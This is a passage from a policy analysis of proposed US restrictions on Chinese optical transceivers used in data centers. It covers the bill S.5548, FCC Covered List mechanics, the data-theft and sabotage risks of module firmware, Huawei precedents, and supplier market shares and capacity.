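Some lawmakers were worried about Chinese optical equipment well before the current draft. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee in 2021 would have given the defense secretary 45 days to start assessing whether buying such equipment from companies that China owned, controlled or supported posed an unacceptable risk to national security. Later, Senators John Cornyn and John Fetterman and two other members of Congress objected to a waiver that let federally funded broadband projects use foreign-made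 optical modules, calling it a potential security threat, according to Federal News Network's *NTIA’s waiver for broadband expansion poses national security risks*.

### The September bill

On September 25, 2026, Cornyn and Fetterman introduced a bill on transceivers with Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ruben Gallego, a Democrat. The bill would stop the federal government from equipping sensitive systems with modules made by Innolight or Eoptolink, according to the Reuters article *US lawmakers aim to keep China’s datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (Alper, 2026). The secretaries of commerce and defense could add other companies to the ban. The government would have five years to comply.

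The bill is S.5548, according to Huxiu's *1700亿市值蒸发* (2026), a Chinese column about the bill's effect on the stock market. The Chinese title given in the column translates roughly as the Protecting National Security Systems from Chinese Optical Transceivers Act.

The sponsors said in a news release that the bill would extend an existing restriction on government semiconductor purchases, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *McCormick, Fetterman cosponsor bill to prevent Chinese-made optical transceivers from being used* (2026). The restriction is probably Section 5949 of the 2023 defense act, which covers chips from three Chinese manufacturers and also gave five years' notice. Agencies could get waivers where needed to protect supply and national security.

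The release's security argument is that advanced transceivers can contain reprogrammable firmware (software stored inside the device), which creates potential risks in national security networks. Supporters also told Reuters that Beijing could use the modules to disrupt access to American AI tools and cloud services.

The bill would do little about that second danger because, according to Huxiu, it applies to intelligence, defense and cryptographic systems and exempts commercial cloud data centers. The column quotes the bank Citi as saying that purchases for such systems were a very small part of the transceiver market and that neither company was thought to be deeply involved in supplying them. A senator could support this bill and still oppose the FCC's draft, which would affect nearly every large data center in the country.

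The five-year period also suggests that the sponsors think the danger lies in the future. If they believed Chinese modules were already copying military secrets, they would presumably want them out much sooner. A more generous explanation is that agencies need the time to find other suppliers, which would show that they depend on Chinese ones.

Some of the sponsors also have local industries to consider. McCormick said the bill would give American manufacturers, including those in Pennsylvania, an opportunity to "build more of this technology at home". Coherent has its headquarters in Pennsylvania, which McCormick and Fetterman represent, and makes lasers in Texas, Cornyn's state. Applied Optoelectronics is based in Texas. These local interests don't make the security concern false, but they may influence the sponsors' position, just as an interest in cheap modules may influence that of the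 cloud companies.

Investors reacted as if the bill were much broader than it is. Innolight, Eoptolink and TFC together lost more than 170 billion yuan in market value on September 28, the first trading day in China after the bill appeared. The Huxiu columnist blamed nervous investors taking profits after a long rise, and expected the bill to have almost no direct effect on the companies' revenue. In the longer term, the columnist worried that the bill could give the executive branch a legal way to impose wider restrictions, for example if officials broadened the definition of a national security system or reclassified commercial data centers as critical infrastructure.

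Unless Congress passes the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Could a module steal data?

Besides its laser and DSP, a transceiver contains a small control chip that runs the firmware. The chip adjusts the laser, measures temperature and light levels, and reports the readings to the host, which is the switch or server that holds the module. The reports travel over a slow management connection, separate from the fast data lanes. The host uses the same connection to change the module's settings and, on many models, to install new firmware.

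The module has no network address of its own, and nobody can normally log in to it from outside. The host requests information and the module returns it. Cignal AI's technical defense of Chinese modules rests mainly on this design. The firm argues that a transceiver has no external management connection, cannot store or analyze the data passing through it, and takes its instructions from host equipment that is not Chinese. It concludes that there is "no bona fide security risk".

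The speed of the data supports Cignal AI's doubts about bulk theft. An 800G module receives up to 100 gigabytes every second. If a manufacturer hid 10 megabytes of extra memory in the module, it would fill in a ten-thousandth of a second at that rate. To steal anything useful, the module would have to recognize valuable data as it went by and keep only a small part.

The module would then have to get the stolen data out of the building. The fiber usually leads to another machine in the same data center, so the module would have to hide the data in ordinary traffic and rely on other equipment to carry it to the internet undetected. Since the DSP that processes every bit is often American, a Chinese manufacturer would have to alter another company's chip or add its own to a small, hot module with little spare power.

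These obstacles make theft difficult but not impossible. A password or encryption key takes up only a few bytes, so a lack of memory would not prevent its theft. Some slower plug-in modules, made for home fiber service, even contain a small computer that runs Linux. An operator would have to know what was inside a particular model before treating it as harmless.

Encryption gives better protection because it doesn't depend on trusting the module. MACsec, a standard for encrypting Ethernet traffic, works on one link at a time. The sending switch or server encrypts each packet before passing it to the transceiver, and the machine at the other end decrypts it after the second transceiver has received it. The contents are therefore unreadable to both modules, although the amount and timing of the traffic and the hardware addresses of the machines on the link remain visible. If a module changes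 a packet, the receiving machine detects the change and discards the packet.

Cignal AI says hyperscalers require MACsec "in many cases", which implies that they do not always require it. MACsec also works only on Ethernet, and some AI clusters connect their processors with InfiniBand instead. Some equipment performs the encryption inside the module, so the operator still has to trust the module. On links without MACsec, a module could read any data that the software had not already encrypted.

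A module cannot simply install malware on a server, because the server treats it as a device to query, much as a computer treats a temperature sensor. A malicious module would have to exploit a flaw in the host software that reads its reports. That is possible, since such software often doesn't check data from hardware carefully enough, but the attacker would need both control of the module and a flaw in another company's software.

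Consultants interviewed by Schuman for Network World disagreed about how serious the security risk is. Aman Mahapatra of Tribeca Softtech thought a ban was likely, but he called a transceiver "a comparatively dumb device" and described the near-term espionage risk from current Chinese models as "thin". He said security chiefs who shifted spending from software supplier risks and stolen logins to this threat would be "responding to headlines rather than risk". Irina Tsukerman, the geopolitical analyst, wanted companies to take data leaks and malware seriously. She pointed out that modern modules often contain firmware, memory and management interfaces, and said some might be able to influence how a data center monitors and manages its traffic.

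Tsukerman's description of the hardware is correct, and it contradicts Cignal AI's claim, taken literally, that a module has no storage. But the memory in a normal module holds its firmware and settings, which is very different from having room to record traffic. Mahapatra and Cignal AI have the stronger case on data theft. An attacker would usually do better to target the software or the servers.

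### Could a module cut service?

Disruption is a more realistic danger than data theft. To steal data, a module would have to find it, store it and send it somewhere, but it could cut a link just by switching off its laser or introducing so many errors that the machine at the other end could not use the signal.

MACsec keeps the contents of traffic secret and exposes tampering, but it can't keep a link running when the laser is off. The lack of an outside connection would make it hard for someone in China to send a command to an installed module, but the manufacturer writes the original firmware and may supply updates. A manufacturer that was hostile, or pressured by an intelligence agency, could plant a fault that appeared later. Cignal AI's description of the hardware is therefore mostly right, but its denial of any genuine risk goes too far.

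Updates reach the modules through the host, so an operator can refuse an update or test it on a few modules before installing it everywhere. But a short test might not reveal a fault designed to stay hidden.

The damage a fault could do depends on how many modules share it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China’s Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026) puts the number of transceivers in a single cluster of Nvidia's GB200 processors at nearly 18,500. A few of these will fail in ordinary use, and operators design their networks to send data around broken links. But if half the modules came from one manufacturer and failed at the same time, the operator would lose more than 9,000, leaving few working routes, and any training run on the cluster would stop.

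Technicians can replace a module in a minute or two, but finding thousands of replacements would be difficult, especially if the spares came from the same manufacturer or every other data center needed them too. An operator could reduce the danger by mixing suppliers within each cluster, but only if it could get enough modules from the others. The security argument therefore depends partly on the supply argument. Tsukerman also linked the two when she listed delayed replacement shipments among the risks, along with corrupted firmware updates and false diagnostic information.

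In normal times, China would have strong reasons not to do this. Once investigators traced a mass failure to one company's modules, customers around the world would stop buying from it and probably from other Chinese manufacturers. An attack would make sense only in a crisis so serious that Beijing no longer cared about those exports. Tsukerman likewise described interference with critical infrastructure as a worst case in a period of high political tension.

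*Chinese Optical Transceiver Ban*, a buyers' guide from the electronic components distributor Fusion Worldwide, reports no publicly confirmed case of a Chinese transceiver supplier gaining access to customers' data. With many millions of modules in use, that is some evidence against widespread spying. It is much weaker evidence against sabotage, because a government that planned to use hidden faults in a war would not trigger them before then.

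Opponents of a ban argue that testing would be better. Flavio Villanustre, chief information security officer of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, told Schuman that the government should require "appropriate testing and quality controls" instead of taking what he called a sledgehammer approach. Security Point Break reports that critics of the FCC's router ban have similarly called for firmware audits or a standard under which manufacturers vouch for their updates.

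Testing could catch accidental flaws and obvious additions, and an operator could check that the firmware on each delivery matched the version its engineers had examined. But testers cannot prove that a complicated device has no hidden functions, and examining a sample does not guarantee that the next shipment is the same. A hyperscaler could afford to keep checking. A smaller company that buys through a distributor probably could not, unless the government or an industry body did the work for it.

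The reported ban has gaps. If it exempts models the FCC has already approved, operators will keep running their Chinese modules and install more of them. A ban that started at 3.2T would not cover any module now in use. Tsukerman expects restrictions on other parts to follow, such as network switches and the controllers that manage servers, power and cooling. Many of those parts would be more useful to a spy or a saboteur than a transceiver, because they control other equipment.

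### Dependence without sabotage

The supply argument for a ban does not depend on the modules containing hidden code. Eight of the world's ten largest transceiver suppliers are Chinese, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, and Innolight and Eoptolink supply most of the high-speed modules in American data centers. The foundation adds that energy companies, telecommunications networks and ordinary corporate data centers also rely on transceivers. It says that in October 2025 Deputy Secretary of War Stephen Feinberg recommended to Congress that Innolight and Eoptolink be added to the Pentagon's list.

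If Beijing stopped exports, installed modules would keep working, but American companies would struggle to finish new data centers and replace worn-out modules. The threat alone might win China concessions in a trade dispute. Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* recounts how China's restrictions on rare-earth exports in 2025 led the White House to retreat from its own limits on chip-design software.

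Opponents of a ban can cite the foundation's finding that Coherent and Lumentum lack scale to argue that a ban would cause a shortage. Supporters can reply that Beijing could pressure the US because American suppliers are too small to fill the gap.

The market research firm TrendForce interprets the proposal as an attempt to reduce reliance on China's optical supply chain, according to the electronics trade publication I-Connect007. Reuters' sources described a different purpose, though officials could easily have both aims.

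### The Huawei comparison

According to Reuters, officials who favor a tough China policy want to avoid repeating the experience with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. American carriers, many of them small and rural, installed Huawei's equipment before the government decided it was a security threat. By the time the FCC barred new equipment from Huawei and several other Chinese companies in 2022, their products were so deeply embedded that removing the risk would take years and billions of dollars, according to CSET's *FCC faces long road in stripping Chinese tech from US telecom networks*. Congress eventually made about $5 billion available to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer.

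Members of Congress have used the same history to argue for early action on fiber-optic cable. In a 2026 news release about a bill to stop federal money from being spent on cable linked to foreign adversaries, Rep. Bilirakis's office warned of "another costly 'rip and replace' effort" if the government waited.

Cignal AI rejects the comparison with Huawei as "spurious". It argues that transceivers lack the outside management connections that Huawei's equipment had. It also estimates that American companies deployed only about $150 million of Huawei equipment, while a transceiver ban would affect all the hyperscalers and roughly half the world's capacity for making modules.

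Someone who controls the equipment that runs a mobile network can indeed do far more than someone who controls a module plugged into it. But the $150 million figure helps Cignal AI's case less than it seems to. If removing such a small amount of equipment turned into a program costing billions, supporters of a ban can argue that the government should act before dependence on Chinese transceivers grows. The gap between the two sums is very large, even though they are not directly comparable because the program also covered ZTE equipment, new hardware and installation work.

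Transceivers would be much easier to remove than Huawei's equipment. Replacing a mobile network means sending crews up towers and moving customers to a new system, while a technician can swap a module by hand. Data centers also buy new modules when they move to faster switches, so an operator that buys Chinese 800G modules today can choose a different supplier for its 3.2T modules.

Dependence is more likely to last because of manufacturing capacity. Each generation of modules that Innolight wins gives it money and experience for the next one, and leaves its competitors with less of both. A buyer may be free to change suppliers in 2028 and still find that nobody else can make enough modules. This is the best version of the Huawei comparison, and it doesn't depend on transceivers resembling Huawei's equipment.

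### How opponents answer

Opponents reply that Chinese modules also depend on American and Japanese chips and lasers. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) concludes that a ban would disrupt "a genuinely interdependent system". Innolight earned 87 percent of its 2024 revenue outside China and Eoptolink 78 percent, mostly in North America, according to the foundation. A Chinese export ban would therefore ruin two of the country's most successful technology companies.

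This makes a sudden cutoff unlikely in an ordinary trade dispute. The rare-earth precedent is less alarming than it looks because China earns fairly little from rare earths, whereas Cignal AI estimates that Innolight alone took in $2.6 billion from data center optics in the first quarter of 2026. But China might accept the loss of revenue if it faced a war over Taiwan, for example. Cignal AI says the United States has limited leverage and could not respond if China withheld important components, which is close to the argument made by the ban's supporters. It also describes the situation as mutually assured destruction, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

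The cloud companies' complaint about idle chips leads to another objection, that a ban would cause the shortage its supporters fear. Beijing might never stop exports, but a ban would certainly restrict supply. Supporters can answer that a planned shortage is less harmful than one that arrives during a crisis, because Washington could set the date, leave approved models on sale and grant exemptions. That is true only if other manufacturers use the time to expand. Otherwise the United States would suffer the shortage and still depend on Chinese modules.

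The independent technology analyst Carmi Levy doubts that a ban would achieve anything. He told Schuman that it might be "little more than a performative stunt", and that Canada was no safer after it banned Huawei and ZTE. He offered no evidence about Canada's security, which would be hard to measure because attacks prevented by a ban can't be observed. His more persuasive point is that Chinese parts are used throughout the technology supply chain. American module makers also use Chinese materials, so a ban on finished modules would remove only part of the dependence on China.

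Even if the United States depends too heavily on Chinese modules, a ban may not be the right remedy. The government could pay for new factories, keep a reserve of modules, or require operators of important data centers to buy from more than one country. Each would reduce Beijing's leverage without taking Chinese modules off the market. The one advantage of a ban over these measures is that it promises other manufacturers a market in which Chinese companies cannot undercut them. They would be more willing to build factories if they believed the ban would last.

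The 3.2T threshold that officials are reportedly considering makes much more sense as a response to dependence than as a defense against spying. It would not affect the Chinese modules that carry data today. But manufacturers are still developing 3.2T modules, and a rule announced now could direct orders for that generation to other companies before Innolight establishes a lead.

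## What the ban would cover

Reuters' sources described a ban on new models of Chinese optical transceivers. How much it covers depends heavily on how officials define "new", "Chinese" and "transceiver", which is why the industry officials who spoke to POLITICO in August worried about scope first. TrendForce, quoted by I-Connect007, said it was too early to call the proposal a comprehensive ban, because nobody outside government knew how officials would define a new model or a Chinese manufacturer, or whether they would allow a transition period.

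Cignal AI illustrated the difficulty with a hypothetical module from TeraHop, the brand that the Chinese company Innolight uses outside China. The module is assembled in Malaysia, and its main chip, a DSP from Marvell, and its optics, from Lumentum, are American. Whether an American data center could buy it would depend on which rule officials choose.

### New models and revised ones

The FCC can treat a product as new even if it isn't a new generation. Under its rules, a company can't modify an authorized device once that device is on the Covered List. The FCC restated in FCC 26-50, the order it adopted on July 22, that a modification is any "change in the design, circuitry or construction". If a listing covered the TeraHop module, Innolight could keep selling the approved version. But if it replaced the laser with a cheaper one, it would need a waiver or an exemption to sell the modified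 version in the United States.

Module makers change their products often. Cignal AI expects another round of cost reductions for 800G modules and many revisions of 1.6T modules, and says both "would certainly be considered new". An approved module that nobody can revise would gradually become more expensive than its competitors, or impossible to build once a supplier stopped making one of its parts.

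The FCC has softened this rule for other products. It has allowed software and firmware updates for approved models in every category it has listed since December 2025. From May 2026 it also allowed limited hardware changes to approved consumer routers for one year, after AT&T, the cable trade group NCTA and the manufacturer Sercomm asked for relief from parts shortages. Transceiver buyers could make a similar argument, but the first hardware waiver for routers came almost eight weeks after the listing.

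Models nearly ready for sale would be in a worse position. A company should not assume that a product is exempt because it developed, manufactured or stocked it before the listing date, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). The product needs its FCC authorization by that date. A cloud company that had spent months qualifying a 1.6T module could lose access to it just before placing an order.

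It may also be hard to check which models are old. Manufacturers of digital equipment without a radio transmitter can generally test it themselves and declare that it complies, without registering it with the FCC. In July the agency proposed a register of such products.

### The company or the place of production

Cignal AI thinks the Reuters report hints at a ban on particular companies. Cignal AI also thinks a rule based on country of origin would be easy to avoid, because Innolight and other Chinese manufacturers have been adding factories in Thailand and Indonesia. Arnold & Porter expects a ban based on place of production, which would probably cover any foreign-made transceiver, including one designed by an American company and assembled abroad.

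The table shows how three possible rules would treat new models.

| Rule | TeraHop module assembled in Malaysia | American company's module assembled in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Bars modules made in China | Allowed | Allowed |
| Bars modules produced by Innolight and other named companies | Barred | Allowed |
| Bars modules made in any foreign country | Barred without an exemption | Barred without an exemption |

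A rule that named Innolight would cover TeraHop because the Covered List extends to a named company's subsidiaries and affiliates. The American parts in TeraHop's transceivers would not exempt them. The FCC treats a company as a producer if it has substantial responsibility for a device's design, development, manufacture or assembly, and says that a listed company cannot avoid coverage by assembling authorized components.

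Cignal AI also asked what would happen if Cisco put its own label on a module that Innolight had made. Under a company-based rule, the module would fairly clearly still count as Innolight's, because the FCC has said since 2022 that relabeling does not change a product's status. Enforcement is less certain, because when a company applies for its own certification of a relabeled product, the FCC receives nothing that links the product to its original manufacturer. The agency has asked for comment on requiring applicants to list every company that produced the device.

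It is less clear whether the ban would cover a module that an American company built in Texas from a licensed Chinese design. The FCC has said it did not intend a design's origin alone to determine who produced a device. In July it was still asking whether its definition should include design at all.

Applicants can evade a rule based on where a product is made by giving a false location. In July the FCC began proceedings against Odyssey Robot, which it accused of falsely claiming that its foreign-made drones were American. The FCC found out only because Odyssey had voluntarily named an American assembler, which denied doing the work.

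The FCC's recent record supports Arnold & Porter's forecast. In December 2025 the agency listed foreign-made drones and their critical components, the first time it had defined covered equipment by place of manufacture. It used the same approach for routers in March 2026 and for robots and power inverters in July. None of these listings applied only to China.

Officials can also combine the two approaches. The December decision separately listed equipment from companies that Congress had identified in the 2025 defense act. A transceiver ban could cover modules made in China and all Innolight modules, wherever they are made.

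A company on the list also faces restrictions that a rule based on place of origin does not impose. It cannot use the self-declaration process for any of its equipment, and it must get a full certification for every modification. Its older products are also at greater risk, because the FCC's June action against approved models applied to equipment from companies on the list, according to FDD. Among products listed by place of origin, the FCC had proposed a similar import ban only for "military-grade" drones and their components, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A rule that named Innolight would therefore pose a greater risk to a cloud company that planned to keep buying its approved modules.

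Precedent may be a poor guide for a product this important, however. A ban on all foreign-made transceivers would affect most of the suppliers that officials presumably want to see replace the Chinese ones. Cignal AI says a ban would have little effect on modules for long-distance links, because companies such as Ciena and Nokia make them outside China. But if those factories are also outside the United States, a ban on all foreign-made transceivers would cover their modules.

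### What happened with power inverters

The power inverter listing shows how much can depend on a definition, and how officials correct one. The July 28 listing defined an inverter as a device that converts direct current to alternating current, or the reverse, and has parts for remote communication or control through Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth or a "similar connection". It did not limit the term to grid-connected equipment, although much of the government's reasoning concerned the electricity grid.

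To define "foreign-produced", the government borrowed a test from the Buy American rules for federal purchases. Under that test, a product is domestic if it is manufactured in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65 percent of the cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029. Morgan Lewis notes that the test generally waives the parts requirement for commercial off-the-shelf products, but the place of manufacture still matters.

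On August 19 the Department of War sent the FCC a second determination, and the FCC (2026) revised the entry the next day. The entry now covers only inverters designed to work in parallel with an electric utility. The department reasoned that a fault in other inverters would have local effects and could not threaten the wider power system. It also decided that inverters eligible for a federal manufacturing tax credit should not count as foreign-produced, because Congress and the president had already chosen to treat them as domestic.

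The same revision made the listing stricter in one respect. The department said that "similar connection" had always included wired connections such as Ethernet, and that an inverter was covered if it could accept a communications part, even if none was installed. Companies that thought their Ethernet-connected inverters were exempt needed to check again immediately, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

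Even a correction made within weeks can come too late for a data center builder who canceled inverter orders in the first week. A builder who relied on a generous reading of the original text could have been wrong about what it covered. Officials also may not be able to narrow a transceiver ban on the same grounds as the inverter listing. They could separate risky inverters from harmless ones by whether the inverters connected to the grid. All the transceivers in a data center connect to its network, so officials would need another distinction, such as speed or the sensitivity of the system.

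Transceivers could be added to the Covered List even if Cignal AI is right that they cannot store or analyze data. A note attached to the list limits each category to equipment with certain risky capabilities, such as allowing someone to see user data or disrupt a network remotely. But the note also includes equipment that poses any other unacceptable risk to national security, and the security agencies decide what qualifies.

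### How conditional approvals work

A manufacturer applies for conditional approval of an inverter by emailing the FCC. The ban still applies to the inverter while the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security considers it, and the guidance sets no deadline for a decision.

Morgan Lewis describes what the applications for robots and inverters must contain:

- **Ownership:** everyone who holds at least 5 percent of the company, the nationality of its directors and executives, and any support from a foreign government.
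- **Supply chain:** the origin of every component, the software and the design, along with any part that has only one supplier.
- **American production:** a dated plan for making the product in the United States, with planned spending and hiring. Someone at the company must send the government quarterly progress reports.

Approvals for drones and routers have been temporary. One that the FCC announced for an Innovation First drone runs until December 31, 2026. Waiting times have varied. The first router approvals, for Netgear and Adtran, came 22 days after the router listing, and Amazon received one the following week, while drone makers waited almost three months for the first approvals of specific models. In a public comment in August, FDD (2026) argued that the agencies used different standards for approvals and that this could slow efforts to secure supply chains.

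If transceivers got the same process, Coherent could apply for modules it assembles in Southeast Asia and offer its plans for American factories in return. An application from TeraHop would be much less likely to succeed. Innolight would have to disclose its ownership and any support from Beijing, possibly to the Department of War, which already lists Innolight as a Chinese military company.

The FCC could list all foreign-made transceivers, as Arnold & Porter expects, and the security agencies could then use conditional approvals to exempt most non-Chinese manufacturers. The result would resemble the company-based ban that Cignal AI expects. But if the approvals came after the listing, American and allied suppliers could not introduce new models while they waited. An agency can approve a whole class of devices at once, and doing so on the day of the listing would avoid much of this delay.

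### Finished modules or their parts

A ban on finished modules alone would still let American manufacturers buy Chinese lasers, circuit boards and other parts, while a ban that included parts could affect almost every supplier. There is precedent for including parts, as the drone listing covers critical components as well as complete drones. The inverter listing does not cover each component separately, but the origin of the parts helps determine whether a finished inverter counts as foreign.

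If the test were based only on parts, the TeraHop module might do better than an American competitor's. The main chip and optics in TeraHop's module are American, while a module from a Texas factory could contain a Chinese laser.

FCC 26-50, the order against the "component part loophole", already restricts some parts. It bans "logic-bearing hardware" from companies on the Covered List, but only in devices that the FCC would have barred if the listed company had made the whole device. The FCC defines such hardware as parts that use digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses a second, or that use radio-frequency energy to process data. A DSP clearly qualifies. A bare laser probably does not, because it has no logic and cannot be programmed. Housings and simple wiring are exempt.

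For now, this component rule does not stop Innolight or Eoptolink from getting new modules authorized, since neither company is on the Covered List. The rule also excludes companies whose products are covered only because of where they were made, so it would not apply to Innolight's parts if the FCC listed all foreign-made transceivers without naming Innolight.

Naming Innolight would have wider effects, which would depend on the wording. If the list covered "optical transceivers produced by Innolight", a new switch with Innolight modules could apparently still get its own authorization, because the entry would not cover a switch even if Innolight made it. But the entry for Huawei covers telecommunications equipment in general. If officials used that wording for Innolight, the component rule could block a new Cisco switch that contained Innolight modules.

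The FCC considered two broader restrictions but adopted neither. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies wanted it to bar devices with any component from a listed company. The agency also considered barring logic-bearing parts from any company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, and it left that option open for a later order. In its economic analysis, the FCC warned that a ban on every component from listed companies could raise prices and cause "possible equipment shortages", because manufacturers would have to trace thousands of parts. ITI made a similar supply argument about transceivers a few weeks later.

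### Did Chinese transceivers escape?

In mid-September, several publications reported that new American restrictions did not cover Chinese transceivers. Lee and Cheng (2026) said so in the headline of their DIGITIMES article, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*, which began with the FCC's component rule. A day earlier, 권 (2026) reported on the Korean site iNews24 that the final rules left transceivers out despite earlier reports of import limits. The article cited the South China Morning Post, and its headline, *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*, described the AI data center industry as relieved.

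The FCC adopted FCC 26-50 on July 22, almost two weeks before Reuters reported the separate draft. The order did not ban Chinese transceivers, and it could not have added them to the Covered List because the FCC needs a security determination first. The September reports therefore gave no evidence of whether the import ban had been dropped.

The order gives the industry less reason for relief than the headlines did. In comments on the proposed rule, Chris McGuire and two Hudson Institute scholars, David Feith and Michael Sobolik, named optical transceivers among the components that an attacker could exploit. The FCC repeated Feith and Sobolik's warning that such risks were "particularly pronounced with data centers". It also asked whether applicants should disclose who made the transceivers in their devices and where they were made. Li's earlier DIGITIMES report, which warned of new compliance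 risks, reflected the order more accurately than the headlines.

### Plug-in modules or co-packaged optics

In most data centers, a technician plugs transceivers into the front of a switch. With co-packaged optics, the manufacturer puts the parts that convert electrical signals to light in the same package as the switch chip. With near-packaged optics, those parts sit beside the package on the circuit board. In both designs, the buyer gets a switch with the optics already inside.

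If officials defined a transceiver as a plug-in module, Innolight could avoid the ban by building the same technology into parts for another company's switch. If they defined it as anything that converts electrical signals to light and back, the ban might cover the entire switch, including one that an American company assembled in Taiwan or Mexico.

Many co-packaged designs also use a separate plug-in laser, which is easier to replace when it fails. The laser supplies steady light and does not carry data, so it is not a transceiver in the ordinary sense. Cignal AI still expects a ban on new designs to affect the lasers assembled in China. Officials would have reason to include these lasers mainly if they were worried about dependence on China rather than data theft.

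Whether the ban covers co-packaged optics as well as plug-in modules may matter more by 2028, when 3.2T modules are due to enter production, because the two designs could by then be competing for the same orders. A ban limited to plug-in modules might push some buyers toward co-packaged optics without reducing their use of Chinese parts.

### The reported 3.2T threshold

The reported 3.2T threshold would avoid some of these problems. Morgan Stanley described it in an October client note, and two of the sources for the November story on AsiaOne said it was under consideration. The story didn't say whether these sources worked in government or industry. That matters because cloud companies would prefer a narrow rule and could benefit from the impression that one was likely.

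A 3.2T threshold would largely settle the question of new models. Chinese companies could keep revising 800G and 1.6T modules, and a buyer could tell from a module's speed whether the rule applied. The threshold would also apparently exempt a 2.4T design that Google is developing with Innolight's participation, according to Cignal AI. The TeraHop module would remain legal under any of the three rules in the table, but Innolight could not sell a 3.2T version.

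The speed threshold would not define what counts as Chinese, and officials would also have to decide how to measure speed. Manufacturers could offer modules just below the limit. Buyers could use two 1.6T modules in place of one 3.2T module, though this would take more space and probably more power. For co-packaged optics, officials would have to decide whether the limit applied to each optical part or to the whole switch.

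Reuters suggested that, besides reassuring American cloud companies, the threshold could avoid antagonizing Beijing and give American optical manufacturers time to expand. It would be less satisfying to the House Select Committee on China, which did not suggest waiting for a particular speed when it urged the FCC to act.

On the day of the first Reuters report, Cignal AI wrote that it "does not expect this measure to stick" and left its market forecast unchanged. Its reasons were the tariff exemption and the trade truce.

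Cignal AI had good reasons to doubt a broad, immediate ban on current generations of modules. Those reasons are weaker against a 3.2T threshold, which would disrupt almost nothing before 2028. The trade truce also did not stop the administration from listing robots and inverters in July, although those listings formally applied to every foreign country, and Beijing may have found them easier to tolerate than a measure aimed openly at Chinese companies. Cignal AI was also writing three months before Reuters reported that officials were still moving ahead with the ban.

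## Whether other suppliers could replace Chinese modules

The harm a ban would do to American data centers depends largely on how many replacement modules other suppliers could make. Counterpoint Research and Cignal AI both doubt that those suppliers could replace most Chinese modules soon. The longest estimates, five to ten years, are for moving the whole supply chain to the United States, which would be harder.

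### What the market-share figures measure

Published estimates of the Chinese share range from about half to two-thirds, mostly because researchers counted different things.

| Source | Measure | Innolight | Most exposed companies | All Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | Module revenue, 2025 | About 27% | – | About 60% |
| Counterpoint Research | Number of modules | – | – | Nearly two-thirds |
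| Cignal AI | Data center optical component revenue, first quarter of 2026 | 34% | 51% (Innolight, Eoptolink, HG Genuine) | About 60% |
| TrendForce, in I-Connect007 | Manufacturing capacity, 2026 | – | 46% (Innolight, Eoptolink, Cambridge Industries Group) | About 56% |

Cignal AI said Innolight's share was higher than the 27 percent in the August Reuters report. That figure matches Counterpoint's estimate for the whole of 2025, but Cignal AI and Counterpoint could both be right, because Cignal AI's own data has Innolight rising from 25 percent in early 2025 to 34 percent a year later.

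Counterpoint and Cignal AI also measure different markets. Counterpoint counts finished modules, while Cignal AI's total of $7.7 billion covers optical components for data centers. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) includes laser makers such as Mitsubishi among the companies it tracks, so the total probably includes some lasers that module makers bought. If so, the Chinese share of modules alone would be a little above 60 percent.

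Chinese companies have a larger share of modules than of revenue, which implies that other companies earn about a quarter more per module. They may charge more for the same product or sell more of the expensive types.

TrendForce's 56 percent is an estimate of manufacturing capacity, some of which may be unused. The headline of *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) calls it "global market share", although the article's summary refers to manufacturing capacity. Capacity is arguably the more useful measure for judging whether other suppliers could replace Chinese modules, and three Chinese exporters account for almost half the world's total.

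### How much output a ban could remove

Cignal AI estimates that Innolight earned $2.6 billion from data center optics in the first quarter of 2026, with more than 60 percent of its business coming from US hyperscalers, which implies about $1.6 billion in module sales to them. Applied Optoelectronics (AOI), a Texas manufacturer that expects to benefit from import restrictions, earned $81 million from data center optics in the same quarter. Replacing Innolight's sales to the hyperscalers would take about 19 companies of AOI's size.

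Innolight's own accounts imply a slightly higher figure of about $1.8 billion. The company earned $2.9 billion in the quarter, 61.7 percent of it in the United States, according to DealStreetAsia's *China's Zhongji Innolight moves closer to HK listing* (2026).

Larger American companies would also struggle to fill the gap. Coherent's revenue was $1.81 billion in the same quarter, according to LEDinside's *Coherent Corp. Reports Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results* (2026), and Lumentum's was $808 million, as Semiconductor Today reported. Their combined revenue, which includes sales of industrial lasers and telecommunications equipment, was about the same as Innolight's revenue from data centers alone.

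Eoptolink and HG Genuine would add to the shortfall. If US hyperscalers accounted for the same share of their sales as of Innolight's, the three companies together would sell them about $2.4 billion a quarter. Suppliers from outside China had sales of roughly $3.1 billion worldwide, so they would have to sell about 75% more to replace those sales.

A ban on only new models would not remove all Chinese modules from the market at once, since approved 800G modules would apparently stay on sale. The reported 3.2T threshold would leave almost all sales of Chinese modules unaffected before 2028.

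Cloud companies could also change where they use each supplier's modules. The FCC controls imports into the United States, so an American company with data centers in Europe or Asia could install new Chinese modules there and save its Coherent modules for American sites. Innolight could sell more to foreign buyers, who would then need fewer modules from its competitors. These changes would ease the shortage only somewhat, because American sites account for so much of the demand.

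The calculation also understates the problem in one way, because Innolight is still growing. Its revenue reached 41.8 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, nearly three times the figure a year earlier, according to Zhongji InnoLight's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Subtracting first-quarter revenue from that total shows that revenue rose by about 2.8 billion yuan, or roughly $410 million, from the first quarter to the second. That increase is about five times AOI's first-quarter data center revenue.

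The same report also cites the research firm LightCounting's forecast that total sales of optical interconnects will rise from $24.8 billion in 2025 to $111 billion in 2030. Suppliers outside China would have to sell about four and a half times as much in 2030 as in 2025 just to keep their share.

### Why module assembly is slow to expand

Cignal AI identifies the main constraint on replacing Chinese suppliers as "assembly, test, and qualified capacity".

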